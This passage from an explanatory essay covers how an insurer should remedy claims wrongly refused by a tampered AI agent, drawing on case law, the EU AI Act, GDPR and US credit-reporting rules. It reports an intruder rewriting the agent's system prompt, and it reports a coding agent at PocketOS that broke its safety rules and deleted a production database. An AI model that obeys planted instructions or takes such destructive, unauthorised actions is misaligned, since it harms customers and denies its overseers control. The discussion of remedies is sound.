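
When an organisation corrects a decision, it should also return any money it took because of that decision. Colorado took $702.10 from Shannon Nelson's prison account for court costs, fees and restitution to victims. An appeal court overturned her convictions and a second jury acquitted her, but the state kept the money. To recover it, she would have had to bring a separate civil claim and prove her innocence by clear and convincing evidence.

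In *Nelson v. Colorado* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that this violated her right to due process. With the convictions gone, she was presumed innocent, and the state could demand no more than minimal procedures before refunding her. Justice Alito agreed with the result but thought restitution raised a separate question, because the state may already have paid that money to victims. The insurer would face a similar problem if it had collected a disputed sum from a customer and paid it to a garage. The customer shouldn't have to wait while the insurer and the garage argue about it.

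In *Commonwealth v. Martinez* (2018), Massachusetts's highest court applied *Nelson* to the drug laboratory cases and ordered refunds of fees, fines and restitution that people had paid solely because of a conviction that was later cancelled. The state could therefore keep a fee that another, valid conviction would also have required. In 2022 the state agreed to pay up to $14 million to settle a lawsuit on behalf of more than 30,000 people, an average of less than $500 each. This was five years after the mass dismissals of Dookhan's cases, so cancelling the convictions had not been enough to get people their money back.

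Later decisions that relied on the wrong one also need review. In *Johnson v. United States* (2005), a man was serving a longer federal sentence because of earlier state convictions. A state court then cancelled those convictions, but the Supreme Court refused to reopen the federal sentence because he had waited more than three years after receiving it to challenge the convictions. An organisation that knows a later decision relied on a wrong one shouldn't leave it to the person affected to challenge it in time. For example, if wrongly refusing a claim raised a customer's premium, the insurer can recalculate the premium when it pays the claim.

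Records that have left the organisation also need correcting. If the agent's log links each outside action to the stored records behind it, as Ding and colleagues recommend, the insurer can list every database, broker and company that received the refusal. It should send each of them a correction and ask whether they passed the refusal on.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act mainly deals with repairing the system. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the organisations that use it (deployers). If a deployer has reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26 requires it to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Neither article requires anyone to reopen past decisions.

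Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If a tampered welfare agent refused people because of their ethnic origin, that would probably qualify, but an ordinary underpaid repair bill probably wouldn't. The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

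Data-protection law already applies and gives the people affected more protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct inaccurate personal data without delay. They must also pass the correction to everyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the agent wrongly recorded a customer as a suspected fraudster, the insurer would have to correct its own file and send the correction to the fraud database.

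The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. When it allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, people can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. Britain relaxed the restriction in 2025 but kept these safeguards. The safeguards help only people who suspect that something is wrong, and few of the insurer's claimants would.

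It is less clear whether the tampering is itself a notifiable data breach. The GDPR's definition includes unauthorised alteration of personal data, which would cover a false note about a customer, but a changed system prompt may contain no personal data. An intruder who could rewrite the prompt may also have been able to read customers' files, though, and the insurer would have to investigate that anyway.

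In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers companies that regularly supply information to credit bureaus and similar agencies, including those that keep insurance claim histories. A supplier that determines its information was incomplete or inaccurate must promptly notify the agency and send the correction, even if nobody has complained. Individuals can't sue over a breach of this duty, so enforcement depends on regulators.

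After the agency deletes a disputed item, the consumer can ask it to notify companies that received the report in the previous six months, or two years if an employer obtained it. A lender that turned somebody down eight months ago would fall outside that period. In such cases, the insurer could give the customer a letter to show to anyone who had relied on the old record.

### Who answers for the agent?

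On 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejected the idea that companies can blame their agents. When a tool does what someone told it to do, he said, nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" He argued that existing consumer-protection law should come before any new statute. *A view from DC*, by Zweifel-Keegan, quotes the remark about tools and reports that the FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR.

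Zweifel-Keegan thinks Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates a de facto federal standard for logging. That seems too strong. Brinsa (2026) is more cautious, noting in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that no rule, statute or court decision backs Ferguson's remarks.

Brinsa also describes a case that doesn't fit Ferguson's analogy very well. In April, a programming agent at PocketOS, a small software company, broke its written safety rules and deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds. Nobody had told it to delete the database, but the company had left the access key it used within its reach. A tampered agent doesn't fit the analogy well either, because the person who gave the instruction was an intruder.

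The insurer promised its customers that it would pay valid claims, and it still owes them the money no matter who planted the instruction. It can try to recover its losses from the intruder or a careless supplier afterwards.

A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but there seems to be no good reason for a customer to do worse when the software makes a decision instead of giving advice.

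### A letter that helps

Most of the laws above specify who must be told, but give little guidance on what would help an individual claimant. A useful letter to one of the insurer's 1,200 claimants might read as follows.

> On 4 May we refused your claim for £1,840 for repairs to your car. That decision was wrong. Somebody had tampered with the software that made it, and we have undone the changes. We will pay £1,840 plus £65 interest into your account by 12 October. You don't need to do anything, and accepting the money doesn't affect your right to complain or go to court. If the refusal cost you anything else, such as car hire or interest on a loan, please tell us. You can call the number on your policy and speak to a person. We reported the refusal to one claims database. We have asked its operator to delete the entry and to tell the two insurers that saw it.

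The letter names the decision, admits the mistake and gives a date for payment. It doesn't ask for bank details, because criminals who read about the tampering may send fake refund letters asking for them. The insurer's name should be on the envelope. Massachusetts prosecutors left their own name off the envelopes of the letters they sent in 2016.

People whose claims are still under review need a different letter. It should say when they can expect an answer, confirm that their appeal deadline has moved, and promise that the review won't leave them worse off. It should also ask for any evidence they still have, such as photographs, before they throw it away.

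An organisation should provide relief without requiring an application when it knows who was wronged and how much it owes them. German benefit law requires this once the authority recognises a mistake in a particular case, although the Bundesagentur für Arbeit says staff have no duty to recheck old decisions regularly. An organisation that has found tampering has a much stronger reason to recheck its decisions, and it shouldn't avoid finding out which were wrong so that it can wait for complaints.

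Applications still make sense for losses that only the claimant knows about, such as the interest on a loan. Where reopening a case could hurt the person, the organisation should also ask them first. A former defendant may not want a new trial, and a large back payment could push somebody over the savings limit for a welfare benefit. Neither problem is likely with most of the insurer's 1,200 claims. If the insurer has the account a customer pays premiums from, it can confirm that the account is still open and send the money there, instead of posting a cheque that the customer may never cash.
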